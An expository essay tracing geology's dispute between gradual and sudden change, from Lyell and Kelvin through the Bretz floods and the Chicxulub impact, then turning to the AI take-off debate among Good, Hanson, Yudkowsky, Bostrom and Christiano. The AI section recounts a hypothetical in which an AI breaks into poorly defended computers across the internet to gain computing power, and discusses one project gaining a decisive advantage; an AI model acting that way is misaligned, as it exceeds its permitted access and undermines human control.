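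On 7 March 1837, after a conversation about uniformity, Lyell wrote Whewell a twelve-page letter, which the archive of Trinity College, Cambridge, summarises under the title *Letter from Charles Lyell*. He was mostly answering Sedgwick, but several of his points apply to Whewell too. Lyell denied having laid it down as an axiom that there had never been a succession of paroxysms. He objected that other geologists assumed paroxysms at the outset, without ever having shown that ordinary forces and time were not enough. He added that uniform causes could produce an endless variety of effects, and that in his first edition he had himself named the appearance of mankind as an objection to absolute uniformity. He thought the deepest prejudice in geology was the difficulty people have in conceiving the cumulative effect of causes over millions of years.

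Lyell's denial is hard to reconcile with his letter to Murchison eight years earlier, in which he claimed that the causes of change had never acted with a different energy. It fits the more cautious subtitle of 1834 much better, and he may have changed his view. His point about prejudice is strong, since Élie de Beaumont did treat a gap of unknown length as if it were a sudden event. None of this answers the objection that the period of human observation may be too short.

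Lyell had a better answer available in his own Sicilian work. Strata extend the record beyond three thousand years of chronicles. If the beds just before human history look like the work of present causes, and the beds before those look much the same, the sample grows with every step back. The 2007 paper on Lyell's "causes now in operation" describes him as doing something like this, and uses Whewell's term for it, the method of gradation. In a passage that Whewell quotes, Lyell also speculated on how differently geology might have developed if it had begun at Catania, under Etna, where earthquakes were familiar and raised sea beds were young. That is Whewell's own worry, applied to place rather than time. But the longer record helps only if geologists count a sharp break in it as a possible catastrophe. Lyell usually read such breaks as missing time, and so discarded the part of the sample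 that could have proved him wrong.

In the 1830s nobody could settle whether mountains had risen gradually or suddenly, because geologists could measure a range's height but had no means of dating its rocks in years. The height is the average rate of uplift multiplied by the time it took. Rocks that stand 3,000 metres above the sea may have risen a millimetre a year for three million years, or thirty metres in each of a hundred convulsions. Lyell could always allow more time for gentler forces to act, and his opponents could shorten the time by supposing greater force.

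## How geology came to accept sudden events, 1862 to today

For thirty years after Lyell's *Principles* appeared, geologists could assume that gradual forces had as much time as they needed to raise a mountain range, because nobody knew how old the Earth was. In 1862 the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tried to calculate its age. His best estimate was about 98 million years, which is too small by a factor of more than forty. Geologists eventually established that the Earth was old enough for slow change to have raised mountains, and then discovered that some sudden, violent events had happened too.

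### Kelvin's limit on the age of the Earth

Kelvin wrote in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) that the question had bothered him for eighteen years. The ground gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth, which must either cool down or generate more. Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions supplied the heat and that electric currents then reversed the reactions, so the cycle could continue forever. Kelvin compared this to believing in a clock that winds itself. He thought the Earth was more like a warship that has been firing for five hours without fresh supplies and has less gunpowder than when it started, however fast it fired.

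To turn this into a date, Kelvin imagined an Earth that began as solid rock at a uniform temperature, T degrees hotter than its present surface. The surface cools almost at once and stays cool, and the cooling spreads downward by conduction. Doubling the depth quadruples the time the cooling takes to reach it. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter illustrate this in American Scientist (2007) with a roast turkey in a freezer, where the outer centimetre cools in about five minutes but the outer two centimetres take twenty.

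After t years the cooled layer is therefore roughly √(πκt) thick, where κ is the rock's *diffusivity*, a measure of how readily heat spreads through it. The temperature rises by T across that layer, so the gradient near the surface, G, is T/√(πκt). Kelvin could measure G, and the equation rearranges to give the age:

t = T² / (πκG²)

Kelvin took T as 7,000°F, based on experiments on melting rock. Underground measurements suggested a gradient of about 1°F for every 50 feet, so G is 0.02. He took the diffusivity, κ, as about 400 square feet a year, based on rocks near Edinburgh. T/G is 350,000 feet, and its square is 122.5 billion. Dividing by πκ, which is about 1,257, gives 97.5 million years. He rounded during the calculation and published 98 million.

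Because T and G are squared, modest errors in either change the calculated age considerably. A starting temperature of 10,000°F doubles the age to 200 million years. Measured gradients ranged from 1°F per 15 feet to 1°F per 110 feet. Kelvin allowed for these uncertainties by giving a range of 20 to 400 million years, but even 400 million was far too short for some geologists. Darwin had estimated in the *Origin of Species* that the Weald, a single district of southern England, was 300 million years old, and the historian Frank James identifies this estimate as the background to Kelvin's attack.

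The same equation was also evidence against a steady rate of change. When the Earth was four million years old, the gradient would have been 1°F in 10 feet, five times what it is now. Kelvin inferred that volcanoes and earthquakes had probably been more violent in the distant past. But he thought the catastrophists were probably also mistaken in believing that catastrophes had destroyed all life at once, and he recommended a "middle path".

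His second limit came from the Sun. The only plausible source of its energy known at the time was gravity, since matter gives off heat as it falls together. Kelvin calculated that this heat could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than about 100 million years. This agreed with his first figure, and the two seemed independent. Kelvin did allow for unknown sources of energy, at least when estimating the Sun's future. The Sun does have such a source, the fusion of hydrogen into helium, which releases far more energy than matter falling together.

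Geologists had no good reply to Kelvin. In 1867 he asked Andrew Ramsay whether the Earth's history might have lasted ten billion years, and Ramsay said yes. Ramsay added that he was as incapable of judging the physicists' reasons as Kelvin was of judging the geologists'. Kelvin answered, "You can understand the physicists' reasoning perfectly if you give your mind to it." Many geologists came to agree with Kelvin. In an 1889 note to a later printing of *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, he wrote that his old complaint about their beliefs was by then nearly the reverse of the truth.

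### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, accepted Kelvin's arithmetic and looked for a mistake in his assumptions. Kelvin had assumed a rigid, uniform Earth whose interior could lose heat only by conduction. In 1895, after failing to persuade Kelvin in private, Perry pointed out in the journal *Nature* that heat might move much more easily deep down than near the surface. If the interior could flow, hot rock would rise and keep the underside of a thin solid lid hot. The temperature gradient at the surface would then stay steep for far longer than Kelvin had calculated.

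If the lid is 50 kilometres thick and the well-stirred interior starts 3,900°C hotter than the surface (Kelvin's 7,000°F), the gradient through the lid begins at 78°C per kilometre. The whole interior then cools as heat leaks out, and with Kelvin's value for diffusivity, the gradient takes about 2.2 billion years to fall to the observed 36°C per kilometre. American Scientist reports that Perry's own figure was anything up to two or three billion years.

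Kelvin knew from the tides that much of the interior is as rigid as steel, and he did not think it could flow. Perry answered that rock can be rigid for a day and still flow over a billion years, citing mine passages that slowly close up. Lyell liked this kind of argument best, in which movement too slow to notice has enormous effects, but hardly any geologists took it up. This was partly because Perry had also proposed a simpler mechanism, in which rock conducts heat better when it is hot, and Kelvin attacked that version. In his reply, which survives as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, he noted that Perry had already had to correct his own mathematics. A geologist's article of the same year, *On the Age of the World* (1895), reported that Kelvin's new experiments had nearly ruled out better conduction in hot rock, and that Kelvin had cut his estimate to about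 24 million years.

American Scientist shows that radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, although most people who know the story believe it was what he had missed. Radioactive heat is spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres deep, but in 100 million years conduction can bring up heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so. Radioactivity mattered because unstable elements decay at known rates, and by the middle of the twentieth century geologists were using them to date the Earth at around 4.5 billion years.

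Kelvin's physics was sound, and his range of 20 to 400 million years reflected the uncertainty in his measurements, but it didn't allow for the possibility that heat moved in some other way than he assumed. He was still right that the Earth has a finite age and is losing heat. The argument ended Lyell's idea of a directionless Earth, though his long timescales survived.

### Bretz and the flood in Washington State

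By the 1920s, a geologist who proposed a gigantic flood could expect opposition, and J Harlen Bretz of the University of Chicago knew it. In the summer of 1922 he began taking students to eastern Washington, where long strips of bare black basalt, known locally as scabland, cut through hills of wind-blown silt. Baker (2008), in *The Spokane Flood debates*, recounts that Bretz's first paper on the scabland carefully avoided any mention of a catastrophe. His second, later in 1923, proposed that an immense flood from the edge of the ice sheet had swept the plateau. By then he had tenure and a seat on the journal's editorial board, and Baker (2024), in *Hypothesizing megaflooding 100 years ago*, adds that Bretz was in a position to approve the paper himself.

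Bretz based his case on features that ordinary rivers don't make, or don't make together. Rivers stay in their valleys, but these channels split, rejoined and crossed the ridges between valleys in hundreds of places, so the water must have filled the valleys and spilled over. He also pointed to dry waterfalls, basins gouged out of solid rock, and mounds of gravel high above the valley floors. He interpreted the mounds as bars, which form under water, and concluded that the water had been deep enough to cover them.

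He also proposed a test. All this water had to leave through the Snake and Columbia valleys, so if they showed no sign of a great flood, his idea was wrong. In 1925 he reported that the flood had stood more than 200 metres above the modern river where the channels converge, and had left a delta of 500 square kilometres around Portland, Oregon. A colleague estimated the flow at nearly two million cubic metres a second, or about 160 cubic kilometres a day.

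Bretz could not say where the water came from. He considered a sudden warm spell, then a volcano erupting under the ice, as happens in Iceland. In January 1927 he presented his case to the Geological Society of Washington, where a series of prepared criticisms followed. William Alden, who had not visited the area, found the amount of water and the short time implausible. James Gilluly calculated that neither a warm spell nor a volcano could supply such a flow. Four great spillways out of one basin have floors at nearly the same height, which suggests that water poured through them all at once. Oscar Meinzer proposed instead that a river had cut them one at a time, at different heights, and that later ground movements had brought them level.

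Baker and GSA Today (2022) both attribute the resistance to uniformitarianism, under which cataclysms were not a respectable explanation. Meinzer's shifting grounds for objecting are good evidence for that view. But Gilluly's objection was fair, because a flood with no known source of water is a weak hypothesis whether or not one accepts uniformitarianism. Bretz later gave up both of the water sources Gilluly had objected to.

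Joseph Pardee of the US Geological Survey had at least half the answer. In 1910 he had described a vanished lake in western Montana, Glacial Lake Missoula, which had formed behind an ice dam and held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water, enough to sustain Bretz's estimated flow for twelve or thirteen days. Pardee suggested the lake to Bretz in 1925. Bretz at first objected that the flood was older than the lake and needed more water, but he accepted the idea by 1928. His critics still disagreed, and in 1938 Richard Foster Flint of Yale attributed one of the main scabland tracts to "leisurely streams with normal discharge", which had filled the valleys with gravel and then cut back down through it. He interpreted Bretz's bars as remnants of old river terraces.

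Opinion began to shift at a meeting in Seattle in 1940, when Pardee described ripple marks on the floor of the old lake. They were shaped like ripples in a stream bed, but they were made of coarse gravel, stood up to 15 metres high and lay as much as 150 metres apart. The lake had drained suddenly and very fast, but Pardee did not say where the water had gone. Members of the audience connected the draining to the scabland, and on the field trip afterwards, at the stops Flint had picked to illustrate his own theory, they argued for a flood.

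Bretz returned in 1952 with two colleagues, one of whom was there to act as a sceptic. New maps and excavations from an irrigation project showed giant ripples on top of many of the gravel bars, including one that Flint had described as a terrace. The results, published in 1956, persuaded most geologists, and later work concluded that there had been a series of floods rather than one. Flint's 1971 textbook still covered the subject in one sentence. In 1979, when Bretz was in his nineties, the Geological Society of America awarded him its highest honour.

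Ice dams still fail today, so only the flood's size was unprecedented. A geologist in 1923 could have accepted the flood while believing that past events had the same kinds of causes as present ones, but not while believing that those causes had never been stronger than they are now.

### An asteroid in a centimetre of clay

The next case involved a cause that no geologist had seen operate on anything near the necessary scale. Near Gubbio in Italy, the geologist Walter Alvarez noticed a centimetre of clay in a bed of limestone 1,300 feet thick. Fossil *foraminifera*, tiny shelled sea creatures, change abruptly from one side of the clay to the other. *The Day the Mesozoic Died* describes what led him to ask how long the clay had taken to form.

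His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested a way to find out. Iridium is very rare in the Earth's crust but commoner in meteorites, and fine dust from space settles on the Earth all the time. If the dust falls at a steady rate, the iridium in a layer shows how long the layer took to build up. So the investigation began with a thoroughly uniformitarian assumption, and the measurement broke it. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they reported the results in *Extraterrestrial cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary extinction* (1980):

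| Site of the boundary layer | Iridium compared with the background level |
|---|---|
| Italy | about 30 times |
| Denmark | about 160 times |
| New Zealand | about 20 times |

A steady fall of dust could not explain a jump like that on opposite sides of the world. A nearby supernova might have, but it should also have left a form of plutonium that the team looked for and did not find. They concluded that an asteroid had struck. To calculate its mass, they estimated how much iridium had fallen over the whole Earth and divided that by the share of iridium in a typical meteorite. This and other estimates put the asteroid at about 10 kilometres across, give or take four. Dust from the impact would have darkened the sky, stopped plants from growing and starved the animals that depended on them.

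The obvious objection was that there was no known crater. Glen Penfield, a geophysicist surveying for oil, noticed a huge buried ring under Mexico's Yucatán coast in the late 1970s, but few people interested in the extinction heard of it. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand, Penfield and others identified the structure, Chicxulub, as the likely site. It is about 180 kilometres wide and contains quartz with a pattern of damage that only extreme shock produces. Its age matches that of the clay. Geologists originally dated both to 65 million years ago, and Astronomy's *June 6, 1980* (2025) notes that the accepted figure is now 66 million.

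Lyell had found no species in common above and below this same boundary, and had inferred an enormous stretch of missing time. Huge eruptions in India were under way at about the same time as the impact, and some geologists think they contributed to the extinction. The case for an impact does not extend to mass extinctions in general. Most geologists blame the largest one, about 252 million years ago, on eruptions in Siberia, which lasted far longer than an impact does.

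### What Gould kept of uniformitarianism

In 1965, fifteen years before the iridium paper, Stephen Jay Gould, then a graduate student, explained why geologists could accept sudden events without giving up their method. He separated uniformity as a theory about the Earth from uniformity as a rule of procedure. He argued that the theory, which he called substantive uniformitarianism, was false and did harm by excluding hypotheses before anyone had tested them. The rule, which *Lyell Interrupted* calls methodological uniformitarianism, assumes only that the laws of nature are constant. Gould added that geologists should not invent a new kind of cause when a process now at work can explain the facts.

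Geologists still accept Lyell's uniformities of law and process, but they have rejected his uniformities of rate and state. Gould went further and said the two they kept didn't need a name, since chemists also assume constant laws and avoid inventing causes without being called uniformitarians.

Uniformity of process is the weaker of the two surviving principles. No one has watched a 10-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth. Geologists can call such an impact a known process only because small meteorites fall and the Moon is covered in craters, so "the same process" has to cover an enormous range of sizes. A rule that broad excludes very little. A geologist in 1980 could still have used it as a reason to prefer an asteroid to some unknown force, but not to judge whether to expect an impact.

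### Punctuated equilibrium and the gradualist reply

Darwin had learned his geology from Lyell and expected species to change slowly and continuously. The fossils seldom show this. A typical species appears, stays much the same for millions of years and then disappears. Darwin blamed gaps in the record, as Lyell had. In 1972 Gould and another young palaeontologist, Niles Eldredge, proposed that the pattern was real. Their theory of *punctuated equilibrium* holds that species hardly change for most of their existence, and that most change happens when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of a species' range and splits off as a new species.

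The burst is sudden only by a geologist's standards, and a biologist who breeds fruit flies would call it slow. Suppose a species takes 50,000 years to form and then lasts five million. The change takes up one percent of its history. If successive fossil beds in a cliff lie 100,000 years apart, there is an even chance that the whole change falls between two beds. The change also happens in a small area, so anyone digging elsewhere will find the new species already fully formed.

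Gradualists used this point to argue that if natural selection works through thousands of generations during the burst, the theory is ordinary Darwinism at a variable speed, and that Darwin had never required a constant one. Richard Dawkins made this argument at length in the 1980s. Others looked for evidence in fossils. Peter Sheldon measured about 15,000 Welsh trilobites and found that the number of tail ribs had increased gradually in eight lineages over some three million years. Lineages like these show that gradual change occurs and that a good enough fossil record can preserve it.

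Its frequency was harder to establish. In 2007 Gene Hunt compared about 250 series of measurements from fossil lineages with three simple patterns of steady change in one direction, random wandering, and no net change. Steady change was the best fit for only about five percent, and the rest divided roughly evenly between the other two. These results count against the steady trend Darwin's readers had expected and support Eldredge and Gould's claim that species often stay the same. They don't show that change happens mostly when species split, which was the more original part of Eldredge and Gould's theory and the part gradualists still dispute.

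### Rare large events from ordinary causes

Bretz's flood and the asteroid had identifiable triggers, but the largest earthquakes may come from the same process that mostly produces small ones. The *Gutenberg–Richter law* describes how often earthquakes of each size occur. If N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, then log₁₀N = a − bM, where a depends on the region and b is usually close to 1. Earthquakes one magnitude larger are therefore about ten times rarer, and each releases about 32 times as much energy.

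If a region has a hundred earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in an average year, the law predicts ten a year of magnitude 6 or more, one a year of magnitude 7 or more, and one a century of magnitude 9 or more. Ten years of records would include about a thousand earthquakes, with a 90 percent chance that none reached magnitude 9. Yet a single magnitude 9 earthquake releases as much energy as a million of magnitude 5, so an average taken over a decade without one would miss most of the energy released in the long run.

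Whewell's objection about short observation applies here too, but small earthquakes carry information about large ones, so an observer can extend the line to estimate the risk of an earthquake larger than any in living memory. The estimate depends on the line staying straight. The line must eventually bend, because a fault has a finite length and can break only so much rock, but the data from small earthquakes don't show where.

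In *Mass Extinctions vs. Uniformitarianism in Biological Evolution*, the physicists Bak and Paczuski asked whether extinctions could follow a law like the one for earthquakes, without an asteroid. In their very simple model, species stand in a circle, and each has a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, the least fit species dies out or mutates and gets a new random number. Its two neighbours also get new numbers, because a change in one species affects those that eat it or compete with it.

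If five neighbouring species have fitnesses of 0.71, 0.90, 0.12, 0.83 and 0.76, the species at 0.12 disappears first. The species at 0.90 and 0.83 disappear too, despite their high fitness, because they live next to it. If the three species that replace them have fitnesses of 0.35, 0.58 and 0.94, the row becomes 0.71, 0.35, 0.58, 0.94, 0.76. The species at 0.35 then disappears along with both its neighbours, and so on.

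After many steps, nearly all the fitnesses lie above about 0.67. When one falls below that, it can set off a chain of replacements that stops after a few steps or runs through much of the circle. Bak and Paczuski call these chains avalanches. An avalanche ten times as large is only about twelve times as rare, so the few biggest account for most of the change. Big and small avalanches start the same way. Mass extinctions occur even though the rule is the same at every step and nothing from outside disturbs the system.

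Newman reported in *Self-organized criticality, evolution and the fossil extinction record* that real extinctions are compatible with a power law in which an event ten times as large is about a hundred times as rare. He took this as possible support for models like Bak and Paczuski's, but warned that the fossil record was too patchy to choose between theories. In *A model of mass extinction*, he then showed that a rival model also accounted for the data. In that model, species die out only when environmental stress exceeds what they can tolerate, with no chain reactions.

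So the distribution of sizes does not show whether the cause came from inside or outside. The iridium and the crater show that the extinction 66 million years ago had an outside cause, and the model gives no reason to doubt that evidence. The model does show that a large effect can have a small, ordinary cause, although Lyell and his opponents had both tended to assume that it could not.

### Rates that depend on how long one measures

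In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler published a compilation of nearly 25,000 rates of sediment buildup, measured over periods from minutes to many millions of years. In every kind of environment he examined, the rates were lower when measured over longer periods. This was because longer periods include more gaps, when nothing settled or erosion removed what had, and not because sediment had built up faster towards the present.

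Suppose a flood lays 10 centimetres of mud on a plain in one day, once a century, and that over thousands of years erosion removes nine-tenths of what the floods bring:

| Period measured | Mud left at the end | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The day of a flood | 10 cm | 36.5 m a year |
| One century | 10 cm | 1 mm a year |
| Ten thousand years | 1 m | 0.1 mm a year |

All three rates are correct, and the first is 365,000 times the last. A geologist who compared a rate from last year's flood with an average from the distant past would conclude that deposition had sped up enormously, even though the plain had behaved the same way throughout. In 1983, Philip Gingerich found a similar pattern in rates of evolution, so it is unwise to compare a few decades of change in living animals with a few million years of change in fossils.

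The bias depends on how the days are chosen. Geologists usually calculate a short-term rate where there is a bed to measure, so they choose days on which something happened and overestimate the pace. A visitor who picked a day at random would almost certainly find no mud arriving and would report a rate of zero. A steady process would give the same rate over a day, a century or ten thousand years. The fact that even quiet sedimentation doesn't is evidence against Lyell's uniformity of rate.

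### How geologists reason now

Few geologists today would call themselves uniformitarians or catastrophists in Whewell's sense, but the word "uniformitarianism" is still in use. In *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*, Romano (2015) collected examples of "ecological", "taxonomic", "physiological" and other uniformitarianisms, and found that the people who use these terms often mean one aspect of the idea and ignore Whewell's definition and Gould's revision of it.

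Philosophers who study geology have shifted their attention from the doctrine of uniformitarianism to how geologists work. Carol Cleland describes historical scientists as looking for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains and its rivals do not. Examples include giant ripples on a supposed river terrace and iridium in a clay layer on three continents or islands. On this view, the size of a proposed event is not evidence for or against it, and geologists should look for traces that a gentler process would not have left.

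Baker, who knew Bretz and worked on the scablands himself, puts more weight on what a hypothesis leads people to do next. Bretz's flood hypothesis led him to look for evidence in the Snake and Columbia valleys, where he might have found none. Baker thinks the critics' real error was to limit in advance what they would investigate. He also thinks Bretz's reasoning best fits Whewell's view that a good hypothesis connects facts that had seemed unrelated and then explains new ones. This is a little generous to Bretz, because many bold hypotheses connect facts and are still wrong, including his own first two about the source of the water.

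Geologists still start from present causes, because they can watch these causes at work and measure their traces. They also use them to recognise when the past was different. River gravels more than about 2.4 billion years old contain rounded grains of pyrite, an iron mineral. In a modern river, pyrite reacts with oxygen and usually breaks down before the water can roll it smooth. Geologists use this chemistry to infer that the air held almost no oxygen when those gravels formed, a condition that no river has been exposed to since.

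## How the AI take-off dispute formed, 1959–2018

Geologists could settle some of their arguments with physical evidence such as gravel, but the people who first argued about the speed of an AI take-off had no direct evidence because no take-off had happened. They reasoned from economic history, nuclear physics and the evolution of the human brain, and imagined machines to fill the gaps. Many of those machines now look dated, but later forecasters took up the same positions.

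### Good's explosion and his critical size

The British mathematician I. J. Good lectured at IBM in December 1958 on machines modelled on the brain. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he supposed that someone had built a good enough machine for, say, $100 million. Its owners could then use it to design a better one. At that point, he thought, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

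Good also guessed that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

The explosion concerns what happens once a machine can design machines, while the critical size concerns how much the world notices beforehand. Someone can accept the explosion and reject the critical size, which is roughly what Paul Christiano did sixty years later. Good wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

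He offered little evidence for the critical size beyond remarking that the chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as the human one, which suggests that a machine with nearly human hardware might still be no more useful than a chimpanzee. Present estimates give humans more than twice as many. In the same paragraph he observed that evolution is wasteful and blind, whereas people can control artificial selection intelligently. By 2018 these two remarks had become opposing positions in an argument.

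The better-known version came six years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first one would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

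Good also answered an objection from the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, so on his view human level was not a natural stopping place. But by 1965 he also expected weaker machines to matter somewhat. Until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, he thought, people and computers working closely together might perform the best intellectual feats, and their successes by about 1980 would encourage large grants.

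Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He showed that each machine could design a better one, but he didn't consider how much better. If the first redesign improves a machine by 10 percent, and each later redesign improves it by half the previous percentage, the machine keeps improving forever but only approaches a total gain of about 21 percent.

### Hanson's growth eras

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the question in detail for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. They later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a sound effect that stands for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.

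Hanson had set out the economic side that June in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular gain in one of them improves the tractor only slightly. Most gains are small and come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. A system with many parts therefore tends to improve smoothly, and the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology affected the figures much.

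Over longer periods, though, Hanson found abrupt changes of rate. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every quarter of a million years. After farming began, the farming population doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, output has come to double about every 15 years. Each switch made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast, and each took much less time than the previous era had needed for one doubling. If another switch followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote, the economy would double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by his own factors gives about three weeks to three months.)

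The man later writers remember as the gradualist expected faster growth than any in history. He even described a threshold effect, picturing human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. When machines are almost as capable as people at most jobs, the water is at the edge of a wide plateau, and a small further rise floods it. He imagined engineers creating these machines by scanning human brains and running the copies on computers. Building one might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less, so trained labour would no longer be scarce.

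Hanson doubted that one machine or team could race ahead of everyone else. He opened the debate by asking readers whether they would invest in an imaginary company called UberTool, which claims its tools for improving tools will soon let it outdo whole industries. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to make itself better at inventing. The mouse spread everywhere, but outside companies developed it over decades, and the laboratory never pulled ahead of the rest of the world.

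Hanson relied heavily on a short record. He was fairly sure of two changes of era in it, and he called two more, involving the growth of brains and of the universe, very speculative. Whewell had objected to Lyell that nobody had watched for long enough to know the average, and the same objection applies to any forecast from two transitions. Hanson admitted that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but he thought it also foolish to ignore the few patterns available.

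### Yudkowsky's closed loop

Yudkowsky thought AI was too unlike farming or industry for a reliable *outside view*, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases. In the discussion of his post *The Weak Inside View*, he complained that Hanson was just extending the same graph outward. Yudkowsky instead took an *inside view*, which reasons from how the particular case works. He called it "weak" because he thought it could support only rough predictions, without dates or growth rates.

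Yudkowsky's main mechanism was a feedback loop in which an AI rewrites its own methods of thinking and so gets better at making further improvements. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that evolution had improved brains without brains improving evolution in return, and that people had then added to their knowledge with brains that stayed much the same. He likened the earlier processes to spending the interest on a bond, and the AI's to using the interest to buy more bonds. He argued that such a loop should either peter out, because improvements stop leading to further improvements, or keep accelerating. Steady progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

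The bond is an awkward example for Yudkowsky, because money reinvested at 2 percent doubles in 35 years along a smooth curve that anyone can follow. One reader objected that if Yudkowsky couldn't calculate the path of a take-off, he couldn't rule out a gradual one either. Yudkowsky replied that the possible speeds run from far too slow to matter to far too fast to follow, and that the human timescale is a narrow "keyhole" between them, which an AI would be unlikely to hit by chance. The reader answered that chance would not set the pace, because people would do the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and it would depend on them for parts even after that. This seems right about the beginning of a take-off, but it applies less once machines do most of the work.

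Besides the loop, Yudkowsky described other ways an AI could speed up suddenly. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then breaks into badly defended computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the extra machines. He added that a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran through two billion cycles, so once programmers learned how to make computers think, that thinking might suddenly run at computer speed. He expected another jump when an AI understood the field of AI well enough to rewrite its standard textbook.

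His picture of a threshold came from physics. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts how Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Whether the chain reaction would grow depended on k, the average number of further fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. A reaction that starts with a thousand fissions will almost certainly have died out after a thousand rounds if k is 0.99, but will have grown to about 21 million fissions per round if k is 1.01. The team added layers one at a time, each much like the last, and k passed 1 between layers 56 and 57.

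The pile is a fair example of steady additions with a sudden effect. But Fermi had calculated in advance where the change would come, so it didn't surprise anyone who knew the critical number, and the team had control rods ready. In 2008, nobody knew what the corresponding quantity was for AI, or whether there was one.

Neither man persuaded the other, and both expected kinds of machine that did not come to lead the field. Hanson favoured copied brains, and Yudkowsky wrote about programs that understand and revise their own code. Today's leading systems are large artificial neural networks that learn from examples and rewards. They are closer to the machine Good expected in 1965, with "vast artificial neural circuitry" and an upbringing like a child's. The 2008 posts did not forecast today's systems, but their arguments about loops, bottlenecks and single teams may still be good.

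### Bostrom's three speeds

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided take-offs into three classes by clock time.

| Take-off | Duration | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Set up new institutions, train experts, test one approach and then another |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond to events, mostly with the plans and institutions they already have |
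| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they prepared in advance |

Bostrom treated the speed of take-off as the effort and skill going into improving the system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Duration interested him partly because it affects how many projects go through the transition together. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If take-off lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival begins and may be able to prevent the rival from ever catching up. If take-off lasts ten years, the two overlap for nearly all of it. Speed therefore affects whether one team can pull ahead, which was Hanson's question.

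These classes measure take-off from the point when AI reaches human level, so they leave out the years before it. Two worlds could both have a six-month take-off, even if weaker AI had transformed the economy over the previous decade in one and hardly anyone had found a use for it in the other. Good's critical size was a guess about those earlier years, and Christiano made them the centre of the dispute.

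### Christiano's argument from slightly worse machines

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano (2018) imagined powerful AI arriving in a world "where everything is already going crazy". He thought his opponents imagined it arriving in a world much like 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage. In support of the first picture, he argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, so before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone will be able to build one that is slightly less capable.

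He then claimed that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. An AI that could do nine-tenths of a research team's work, with people doing the rest, would still be useful to the team. Many people are looking for ways to profit from AI, so somebody would build and use the worse version as soon as it made money, and its effects would appear first. Extremely capable AI would therefore arrive after merely very capable AI had already sped up the economy and changed the military balance.

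Christiano thought that this reasoning had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War held a few tons of explosive, while the first atomic bomb released as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons. No slightly worse atomic bomb with nearly the same effect came before it, because a chain reaction that falls short of critical produces almost no explosion. But nuclear physics provided strong, specific reasons to expect that jump. Christiano said that similarly strong arguments about AI would persuade him, but that he hadn't found any.

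He considered several arguments for a sudden jump. He answered the argument from self-improvement by saying that a weaker AI would also improve itself, only more slowly, so a weaker version of this loop would come first. Another argument was that enlarging a trained model might produce a jump, and he replied that someone would have trained a smaller one earlier. Others held that AI depends on a single undiscovered trick, or that ability leaps once a machine can learn anything. He saw no reason to believe in the trick, and he expected AI to become general in that sense well before it was transformative.

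The argument depends mostly on the step from "slightly worse" to "almost as large an effect". This step holds for a machine that can share a job with people, but not for a bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river. Yudkowsky argued against it in a discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The last step is also weak, because a company might keep its best system for internal use, and the earlier effects would then happen out of sight.

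### Why "slow" is fast

Under Christiano's test, a take-off is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling, because output would usually double over any four years that included it.

Suppose output starts at 100, rises to 110, 126, 155 and 205 over the next four years, and reaches 420 in the fifth. It doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, so the take-off is slow. If output instead rises to 103, 106, 109 and 113, then to 230 in the fifth year, it doubles in a single year with hardly any earlier sign, and the take-off is fast.

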